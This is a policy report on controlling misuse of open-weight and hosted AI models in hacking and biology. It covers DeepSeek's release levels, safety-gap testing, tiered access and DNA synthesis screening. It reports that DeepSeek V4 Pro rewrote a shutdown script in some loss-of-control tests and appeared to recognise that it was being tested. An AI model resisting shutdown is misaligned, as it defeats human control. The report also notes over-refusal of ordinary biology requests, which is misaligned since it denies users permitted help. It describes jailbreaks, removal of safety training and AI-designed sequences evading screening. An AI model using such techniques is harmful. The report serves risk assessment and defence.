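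Someone who needs only one slow copy could use fewer chips. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten could barely hold the 1.4 terabytes of weights, and perhaps 16 could do useful work. Even 16 is a conspicuous order from an individual. Requiring cloud companies to check the identity of anyone renting 16 or more such chips would affect relatively few customers and cover most people who wanted to run K3 privately in the cloud.

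Most attackers would find it easier to pay a host for each request than to rent a whole cluster. AISI estimated that one long attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. At those prices, checks on hosts matter more than checks on people who rent clusters. An American rule would cover American hosts, but an attacker could send requests to a host in another country. Banks and card companies could make it harder to pay hosts that refuse to check their customers, though some of those hosts would accept cryptocurrency.

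The amount of hardware needed to run a capable hacking model can fall quickly. Accounts of GLM-5.3's size differ, but even the larger figure, eWeek's 700 billion parameters, is only a quarter of K3's. In the same compressed format as K3, its weights would take about 350 gigabytes and fit on three H200s. So about a month after K3's weights became public, a model better at hacking than K3 could run on a single ordinary AI server. A threshold of 16 chips would miss it. To catch it, cloud companies would have to check everyone who rents a server with a few good chips, including many students, researchers and small businesses.

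A model with K3's abilities would have to be about 44 times smaller than K3, or about five and a half halvings, to fit on a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. This would take almost three years if the size needed for a given ability halves every six months, and about 16 months if it halves every three months. Both rates are assumptions, but Epoch AI found that models for consumer graphics cards catch up with the frontier within about a year, which suggests the faster rate. By then, people will no longer need a host to run a model that hacks as well as K3 did in July 2026, although they will still need one for the largest models of the day.

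Hosting will limit the scale of attacks for longer. AISI allowed each attempt at The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If the model writes a tenth of them and a home computer produces 50 a second, a full-length attempt would take more than two days, not counting the time to read the rest. A patient attacker with a single target could accept that. Someone who wanted to attack a thousand companies in a week would need several hundred such computers, and would probably have to rent them or break into other people's.

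## Safety conditions for releasing model weights

Checks on hosts and cloud companies will reach fewer users as capable models get smaller, so safety depends more on what developers do before they publish a model. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that lets anyone download, use and change its models, set out conditions for future releases in a 12-page document. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) presents it as China's first risk policy written specifically for open weights.

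### DeepSeek's three levels

The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the resulting levels:

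| Level | Capability in one area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | An ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Also an analysis of red lines, protective measures and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Also a documented safety margin |

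A *red line* is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after protective measures. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists what DeepSeek must record when it estimates a risk: the severity and likelihood of the harm, the uncertainty of the estimate, and how much risk the release adds, both by itself and cumulatively. The cumulative figure is a good addition because tests of marginal risk usually miss a series of small increases.

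DeepSeek rates each area separately, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A mediocre model that was unusually good at virology would therefore still face the stricter conditions. The 2025 US rule on chips and weights used an average of general benchmarks and could have missed such a model.

The levels shift whenever another company publishes model weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so a DeepSeek model that is slightly worse at hacking now counts as L1 in that area, although in May it would probably have been L3. Basing the level on what is already available is reasonable for a single release, since an attacker could download K3.1 Pro instead. But it lets the least cautious company decide what everyone else may publish under the ordinary procedure. L1 models can also still do harm. The tool an attacker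 used against South Korean banks this autumn ran on a DeepSeek model.

The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also promises to keep the people who test models organisationally separate from those who release them. That should help, but the committee's regular members still work for a company that gains from releasing models.

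Outsiders will find it hard to check the committee's decisions because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins. Even the choice of level can be debatable. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at detecting software flaws but was much worse at exploiting them, so a committee applying DeepSeek's policy could have defended either L2 or L3.

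DeepSeek promises that the *model card*, the document accompanying each release, will summarise the test results and the reasons for publishing. Other people can then test the model and see whether they agree, but by then it is too late to stop the release. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, notes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Having an outside tester confirm the level before publication would remove much of this doubt.

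### Openness and security in China

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance open release against security. Webster notes that President Xi Jinping called in July for more open source and sharing, but he also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and for better measures against loss of control. Some observers had concluded from the call for openness that China would support open weights whatever the risk. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, similarly found that government support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but might not continue.

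China gains a lot from open release. Publishing weights puts Chinese technology into foreign products and attracts customers, investors and engineers. It also suits companies that are short of chips, because other people supply the computers that run the model. American chip controls may therefore have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their weights, even though the controls were meant to slow the spread of AI.

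Webster doubts that the Chinese government would stop these releases for fear of political dissent, since it already monitors the country's internet closely. A cyberattack on important Chinese systems or proof that a model could help create a new pathogen seems more likely to make it act. Even then, officials might require safer training data or better refusals instead of banning publication.

Chinese officials may also expect American companies to run into any new danger first, because Chinese models are about six months behind. This would give them some warning about a model that behaves in unexpected ways, but less warning about misuse, because criminals can do things with downloaded weights that they can't do with a closed American model.

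In August, Webster asked whether officials would accept the release of a model as capable as Mythos. Chinese companies have since published GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so officials seem to have accepted that level of hacking capability so far. However, Beijing was reportedly also considering export restrictions.

Companies can also choose to hold models back. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 on its own servers, probably for business reasons, but published its best weights again with Qwen 3.8. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November Tencent had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release. DeepSeek's policy goes further by setting conditions for models that do not exist yet.

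### What a developer gives up

A developer fully controls a model only until it publishes the weights, because afterward it can't recall the copies or see what people do with them.

The developer can publish a corrected version, but this is much less effective than a software patch. People install a patch for PHP because the flaw puts them in danger, but a criminal has no reason to switch from a model that helps with crime to one that refuses, and the old copy keeps working.

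The developer's safety tests also become less relevant. Users retrain the model, compress it, merge it with others, connect it to tools and upload the results, which other users then change again. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that people can learn little about these modified versions from a test of the original, and that no mechanism exists for testing them before people use them.

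*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by retraining it for ordinary purposes, sometimes without standard tests detecting the change. For example, a hospital could weaken a model's safeguards without knowing it by adapting the model to summarise patient records.

Licences offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese researchers used one of Meta's open models for military purposes, even though the model's licence prohibited military use.

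### Testing what others could do with the weights

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore needs to test both the original model and what other people could turn it into. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. It had already delayed the release, citing safety concerns. To estimate the worst case, its researchers trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, then compared them with other models.

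Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, summarises some of the results. On a test of troubleshooting and practical biological knowledge that textbooks often leave out, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already available to download, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human experts' score.

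OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, and published the weights in August 2025. The best argument for the release is that an attacker without gpt-oss could have used R1 or Kimi K2 with much the same result. This is also worrying, because it implies that several downloadable models were already close to expert level on this test, and OpenAI had no control over the others.

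Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a way to measure what a developer misses by testing only the finished model. They estimate a model's *effective dangerous capability* as

*E = a × c*

where *a* is the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and *c* is the share of dangerous requests it agrees to answer. The *safety gap* is the difference between *E* without safeguards and *E* with them.

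Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly and complies with 10% of dangerous requests, so that *E* is 0.07. If someone removes the safeguards and compliance rises to 90%, *E* becomes 0.63 and the safety gap is 0.56. In this hypothetical case, a developer who measured *E* only with the safeguards in place could underestimate the danger by a factor of nine.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size, which makes sense because a small model has little dangerous knowledge for its refusals to hide. The questions test knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack, so the results are better for comparing models than for predicting harm.

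More recently, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) examined the August version of DeepSeek's main model. DeepSeek paid for the work but could not change or block the findings. Concordia, a safety consultancy in Beijing, also helped write the framework from which DeepSeek took its categories of red lines, so it is not fully independent of DeepSeek.

Concordia found V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open-weight models in every area it tested. Under the new policy, the model would therefore probably be rated L1 in every area, so DeepSeek could publish it without the committee's approval. Yet V4 Pro did better than human baselines on some biology tests and could help people find and exploit software flaws. It could not complete an attack on a live target by itself.

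Protections that are not included when a model is downloaded made a large difference in Concordia's tests. When Concordia tried to get past the safeguards, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External safeguards, such as filters on the provider's servers, improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points. In 40% of relevant cases in loss-of-control tests without these safeguards, the model rewrote a script that would have shut it down, compared with 12% when they were on. Concordia advises caution about such results because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test.

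Concordia's test was still easier to pass than the one OpenAI gave gpt-oss, because Concordia sent its requests to a hosted copy and could not find out what the model would do after someone had altered the weights. DeepSeek's policy requires tests without external safeguards before any open-weight release, but these tests seem to leave in place the model's own refusals, which a serious attacker would remove. If the safety gap keeps growing with model size, DeepSeek's test will be most misleading for its largest models, which are also the most likely to reach L3.

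Even a very demanding test may not establish that a release is safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but not that it is safe. That same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. This is a serious problem for L3, because a safety margin is a claim that the model is safe enough. The committee may never approve an L3 release if it demands proof, but otherwise it would have to rely largely on opinion to judge the margin.

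Zhang proposes describing the attacker before running the test, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. If a novice with $1,000 and a weekend fails to do anything harmful with a model, that is weak evidence that a trained team with a year would also fail. Writing the description down in advance also makes it harder for a developer to pick a more convenient attacker after seeing the results. The description would make clear which attackers the developer thinks the model is safe from, though it wouldn't prove that the model is safe.

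### Protections that survive a download

At L2, DeepSeek's policy prioritizes protective measures that still work after release. Most of the measures that protect a hosted model stop working once the weights are released, which leaves only those a developer can build into the weights.

The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but this protection is weak. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200 of computing. Some developers seem to put little effort into safety training. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking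 test.

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, a method that held up well against later tampering in research cited by the second *International AI Safety Report*. An attacker then has less to uncover, because the knowledge is missing from the model rather than hidden in it.

Filtering training data has limits too. A developer must do it before the main training run, so it does not help with a finished model that turns out to be dangerous. Someone who has the missing material can train the model on it later or paste it into a request. Filtering also probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on how to make a virus more infectious and still have a useful general model. But finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing it, so a model without that skill would be a poor programmer, and few people would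 want to download it.

*Unlearning* means removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a model after training. It is more convenient than filtering because a developer can respond to a bad test result without retraining the model from scratch. But Dombrowski and colleagues cite research in which further training restored the unlearned abilities, which suggests that some methods hide knowledge rather than erase it.

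Other researchers are trying to make models *tamper-resistant*, so that removing the safeguards fails or takes much more effort. Dombrowski and colleagues note that small differences in how someone retrains a model can defeat safeguards meant to resist tampering. A developer who tests only a few kinds of tampering may therefore wrongly conclude that the safeguards work. Özcan and colleagues also mention encrypting the weights so that only authorised users can modify them. This would remove one of the main reasons for open weights, since a hospital or a university often wants to adapt the model for itself.

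In 2025, Özcan and colleagues considered unlearning and tamper resistance promising but at an early stage. Filtering currently has the best evidence of the three, at least for biology. For hacking, none of them looks good enough to justify publishing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous, so the decision still depends mostly on what the model can do without its safeguards.

### Releasing weights in tiers

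A developer also has options between publishing the weights for everyone and keeping them on its own servers. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on how much safety the developer can demonstrate. Anyone could still download most models. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download its weights. Özcan and colleagues compare this to UK Biobank, which lets approved researchers use sensitive medical data under security rules. Other researchers could use a *sandbox*, a controlled environment for experimenting with the model without getting its weights. A developer would not release a model if it could not do so safely in any of these ways.

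Letting approved researchers download the weights seems to be the weakest part of this approach. One careless or dishonest person can put the weights online, and the chance of that grows with each approval. A sandbox avoids this problem, but somebody has to pay for the computers and monitor what people do with them.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* has three tiers, based partly on what people need a model for:

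- **Learning:** deliberately limited models for students, teachers and the public, which anyone may download.
- **Exploration:** stronger models for researchers and businesses, with registration, identity checks and monitoring as capability rises. Some of these could have open weights.
- **Frontier:** the most capable models, which only vetted organisations may use and nobody may publish.

The proposal rates a model from 1 to 3 on its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the possible consequences in the field where people use it (*D*), and its declared purpose and demonstrated safety (*S*). The highest rating decides the tier:

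*T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)*

Suppose a company makes a homework helper with modest abilities but lets it operate for days and take actions outside the classroom without asking anyone. It might score 1 for everything except autonomy, where it scores 3. The autonomy score would put it in the frontier tier, even if the company called it educational. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would assign the tiers.

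This is stricter than DeepSeek's policy because the tiers depend on what a model can do, while DeepSeek looks at how it compares with others. If a new model were slightly worse at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek could treat it as L1 for hacking and publish it. A regulator using the tiers would probably put it in the frontier tier and forbid publication, even though anyone can download K3.1 Pro. This would deny honest users a useful model while barely inconveniencing attackers. But DeepSeek's approach can't stop the general level of risk from rising unless the committee gives real weight to the cumulative risk it has to record.

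### Developers who ignore the tiers

Both proposals work only if nearly every capable developer follows them. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with extra protections because it might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure weapons knowledge, so the R1 update may have been less dangerous than Claude Opus 4, but nothing prevented DeepSeek from publishing an equally dangerous model.

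The problem gets worse as more developers become able to build models with dangerous capabilities. If each of 5 developers has a 10% chance of publishing the weights of a model with a particular dangerous capability in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. With 15 developers, it is 79%. The 10% is only an illustration, and real developers watch each other, which could make them more or less careful.

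Suppose five leading companies keep such a model private and a sixth, four months behind, ignores the tiers. The five companies' restraint gives defenders about four months. After the sixth company publishes, the others could keep withholding their models, but this would do little to stop misuse and they would lose customers. Under DeepSeek's policy, the sixth company's release would also make it easier for DeepSeek to publish an equally capable model. This removes a restriction that would no longer serve much purpose, but it also makes DeepSeek's caution depend on every other company holding back.

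*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* concedes that weights will leak and that some developers will publish anyway. It claims only that tiers would make frontier releases rarer and more costly, and it asks regulators to coordinate across borders. Özcan and colleagues hope that national safety institutes will agree on common tests. These would help careful developers and embarrass careless ones that published a model after it failed, but they would not stop a developer that was indifferent to embarrassment.

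Webster thinks the Chinese government can prevent Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. Since Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, the government's decision would matter more than any voluntary scheme. If it made something like L3 compulsory, Z.ai and Moonshot would have to follow the same rule as DeepSeek, and none of them would lose customers to the other two by being careful. Developers elsewhere could still publish weights, but Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, is about three months behind K3.1 Pro, so equally capable models would be released a little later.

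## Biology: limits on models and screening of DNA orders

DeepSeek's policy applies the same three levels to biology as to hacking, but a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Companies sell much of the material and equipment, so they can check who is buying and why.

Mistakes are also harder to correct, since a vaccine takes far longer to reach people than a repair to Firefox. The evidence is weaker too. Security researchers can count flaws, repairs and break-ins, but biological attacks are so rare that nearly everything known about AI's contribution to them comes from tests.

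### Thresholds for general models

Some developers set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they promise stronger protections. A model reaches Anthropic's first biological threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific background, such as an undergraduate degree, to make or obtain a biological weapon and use it. OpenAI's "High" threshold is similar. Both companies have a further threshold for more serious help, such as enabling experts to create new kinds of threat.

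In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model had crossed the first threshold. According to *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (Adler, 2025), Anthropic guarded the weights more closely, made the model refuse questions related to biological weapons, and strengthened its defences against universal jailbreaks.

Those defences relied on classifiers that check the user's questions and the model's answers. Anthropic had earlier tested such classifiers on 10,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the success rate of these attempts from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but they increased the computing power needed to run the model by about 24%.

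Adler, who used to lead this kind of testing at OpenAI, thought Anthropic had set a reasonably high standard. His criticisms were that Anthropic may not have pushed the model hard enough to find its full abilities and that it appeared to have loosened its own security commitments shortly before the release. No American law required any of the protections, so a competitor could skip them and release its model sooner.

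OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, without definite evidence that the model had crossed the company's threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Such caution is sensible, because a conclusive test would require novices to try to build a weapon. But a company with poor tests could also fail to rule out such help from a harmless model.

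By June 2026 Anthropic was restricting much more than questions about weapons, because Fable 5 diverted most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model when it launched. This was a real drawback for biologists, who were paying for the better model and mostly had harmless questions.

None of this binds the developers of open-weight models. Adler's main worry was that a company like DeepSeek would soon publish a model that was as capable in biology as Opus 4 and that anyone could use without safeguards. Concordia AI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and SaferAI's for GLM-5.2 suggest, though only indirectly, that the worry was reasonable.

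### Whether AI helps novices

A model can do well on a biology exam without being much use to a novice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial of whether models help novices in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

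The main outcome was whether participants completed a sequence of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Even if twice as many people had finished with AI as without it, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant.

The other results weakly suggest that AI was useful. The AI group succeeded more often on four of five individual tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%), although none of these differences was statistically significant. Across the pooled tasks, success was an estimated 1.4 or so times as likely with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before they failed.

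Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Much laboratory skill consists of things like keeping samples free of contamination and recognising healthy cells by eye, which may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets for which experts' scores were available.

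This study was small. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice work, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did the coding tasks, usually one each. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so much of the improvement may have come from people copying the models' answers. Copied answers would still help an attacker who needed only a plan. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which suggests that many safeguards in use at the time were weak.

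Anthropic's own trial of Opus 4 also tested planning rather than laboratory work. Small groups had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic considered this close enough to its threshold to justify the extra protections.

These studies suggest that in 2025 AI helped novices a lot with knowledge and planning but only a little, if at all, with laboratory work. They are weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might benefit more from advice on an unfamiliar problem. They are also out of date, because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. A model that can point out mistakes in a video of someone's work might teach practical skills better than one that mostly exchanges text.

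### Biological design models

A *biological design model* learns mainly from genetic sequences or protein structures, and can predict how a protein will behave or propose a new one. General models can increasingly do some of this work or operate the specialised tools for the user. Biological design models still need separate treatment because they have different developers and usually fewer protections. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also treats general models, biological tools and biological data as separate problems.

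Universities, non-profit institutes and small companies release many of these models, and scientists expect to be able to download them. In 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used such models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of nearly 300 designs worked. These viruses do not infect people, and the scientists hoped they would help treat bacterial infections, but the experiment showed that AI can design a working virus.

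Epoch AI surveyed roughly 370 of these models and found safeguards on about 3%. The problem is smaller than this figure suggests, because many of the models do nothing that would interest an attacker. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience produced a more useful count in 2025, when they assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in their highest category of concern. Eight of those 13 were fully open.

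A developer can keep a risky model on its own servers and let only approved scientists use it, which biosecurity researchers call *managed access*. The company EvolutionaryScale did something close to this in 2024 with its protein model ESM3, publishing a small version and offering larger ones through a hosted service. But a university laboratory may not be able to afford to vet users and run servers for years, so a funder or government would probably have to pay. Many scientists would also be unable to adapt the model to their own work.

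The other main option is to leave sensitive material out of the training data. The Arc Institute did this with Evo 2, a model it published in 2025, by excluding viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. As a result, Evo 2 performed poorly on those viruses. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on publicly available sequences.

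That result is discouraging for data that anyone can already download, but less so for unpublished data. In February 2026, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data into five levels. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to new data that could teach a model how genetic changes make a pathogen more dangerous, and approved researchers would use such data in secure computing environments.

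Restricting new data seems more promising than restricting old data. Producing sensitive results takes skilled people and expensive experiments, so withholding them could delay an attacker for longer than withholding a model that another developer will match within months. But vaccine researchers need some of the same data, and someone has to decide which results are sensitive before they are widely known.

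### How DNA screening works

A biological design on a computer is harmless until someone makes it. Laboratories commonly order custom DNA online from commercial suppliers, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this step from digital sequence to physical material as the key chokepoint for stopping misuse. In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer. Leading suppliers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen their orders.

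Suppose a vaccine researcher at a university orders a gene that comes from a dangerous virus. Screening has three stages:

1. **Checking the order.** Software compares the requested sequence with a database of *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The gene matches one, so the software flags the order.
2. **Checking the customer.** The supplier confirms who the researcher is, where the researcher works and whether the university has a legitimate use for the gene. It may also ask for proof of legal permission to have it.
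3. **Following up.** A specialist reviews the match and the customer's answers. The supplier then fills the order, asks for more information, refuses, or refers the case to the authorities.

The customer check lets the vaccine researcher buy the gene but stops a stranger with no laboratory from doing so. *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) recommends a standard procedure for the last stage and legal protection for suppliers that report suspicious orders in good faith. Without these measures, suppliers may refuse too many honest customers or avoid trouble by not reporting suspicious ones.

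A *benchtop synthesiser*, a machine that makes DNA in the customer's laboratory, lets the customer bypass the supplier's check on each order. Manufacturers can build the check into new machines to block unapproved jobs. Peresson and Stadler also want machines to record who uses them and when, because unusual patterns could reveal suspicious activity that no single job would.

### Sequences designed by AI

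Screening software traditionally looks for sequences that resemble known threats. A design model may be able to propose a protein that does the same thing as a known toxin but has a rather different sequence. Scientists at Microsoft and several other organisations tested this in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI to create more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening tools, which missed many of them.

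The researchers warned suppliers and the makers of screening software before publishing, and the makers of most of the tools updated them. On average, the tools then caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their original function. The researchers worked only on computers and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have worked.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) followed up by testing shorter fragments of such variants. Two of the four updated tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA or RNA), and the other two did better after further upgrades. The tools therefore exceeded what the US government's 2024 rules required. Horvitz still thinks new methods are urgently needed, because future designs may resemble known threats even less.

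Developers of design models could help by marking the models' output. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A supplier that detected the watermark would know which model had produced the design. This could help investigators and reassure suppliers about designs from well-guarded models, but an attacker would presumably choose a model that adds no watermark.

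The October 2025 study is a fairly encouraging precedent because the researchers found a weakness and the software makers fixed most of it, much as browser makers fix flaws in their software.

### What the law requires

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy to replace a framework from 2024. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that people and organisations with federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers. The British and European rules are at different stages:

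| Place | Status in December 2026 | Who has to comply | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued, full force in October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, who must use approved suppliers | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024 | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary | None |
| European Union | Proposed law, adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue |

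Approved American suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test the screening services, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. New benchtop synthesisers must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

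The stronger checks came after a delay. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* notes that the 2024 framework would have introduced screening down to 50 nucleotides in October 2026. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, but it arrived 15 months after the deadline. The same paper cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and the new policy does not bind that research.

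British guidance is voluntary but fairly detailed. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that under this guidance suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask regular customers to update their information every 18 months. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. But the Act covers much else, and Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) reported in June that ministers disagreed over longer monopolies for drug makers. That dispute could delay the rules on DNA.

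Mehta and Hopkins found no national screening policy in China or India, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the international consortium. American buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins think an American screening law could affect roughly half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep their American customers.

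### Whether screening is enough

Like other downstream controls, screening works whichever model the customer used, and it places little burden on most honest customers. It also fits the evidence on novices, because AI already seems to help them a lot with planning, and screening acts on the physical work instead.

Screening also appears to be good value. Peresson and Stadler cite a RAND Europe study which estimated that compulsory screening across the EU would bring benefits of €4.6 billion a year, or about €6 in avoided losses for every euro spent. Voluntary measures would bring only €193 million a year. These estimates must depend heavily on guesses about how often a rare disaster would happen, but the large gap between them is plausible, since someone with bad intentions will look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

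The American policy leaves that person a fairly large gap, because biologists with federal grants will have to use an approved supplier but private buyers without grants may use any supplier. Companies that serve both groups might screen everyone, but those that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for it. Many large suppliers want Congress to require screening across the whole market, partly because they now compete with firms that avoid the cost.

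*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further objections from three American researchers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but worries that people could evade it by splitting an order among suppliers. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST has enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use and that scientists can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA.

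Better rules could fix some of these problems. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, would have the Commerce Department regulate the gene synthesis industry. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the bill would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and would test them with simulated attacks. *AI Can Already Evade DNA Synthesis Screening* (2026) objects that the bill does not address AI-designed sequences. NTI wants Congress to combine the Senate bill with a similar House bill early in 2027 and have NIST include AI-designed sequences in its tests.

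Even good screening will miss some orders. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and each of them catches 90% of dangerous orders. A dangerous order placed with a random supplier would then have a 72% chance of being caught. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen would be much more likely to avoid detection, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that information hard to find.

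Reporting is at least as important as refusal. If the same attacker ordered from two suppliers chosen at random, the chance that at least one would catch the order would be about 92%. If that supplier only cancelled the sale, the attacker could keep trying, but if it told the authorities, each new attempt would increase the risk of arrest. The new American policy's reporting rules could therefore add a lot of protection, as long as somebody investigates the reports.

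The case for model controls is strongest for threats that DNA screening would miss. A hosted model can refuse to help with any route to a biological weapon, including those that need no synthetic DNA, and its provider may notice a worrying series of questions long before anyone places an order. The stricter American rules will not fully apply until October 2027, and the European ones will come later. Until then, classifiers on hosted models seem worth their drawbacks, though providers should exempt verified biologists from the excessive blocking.

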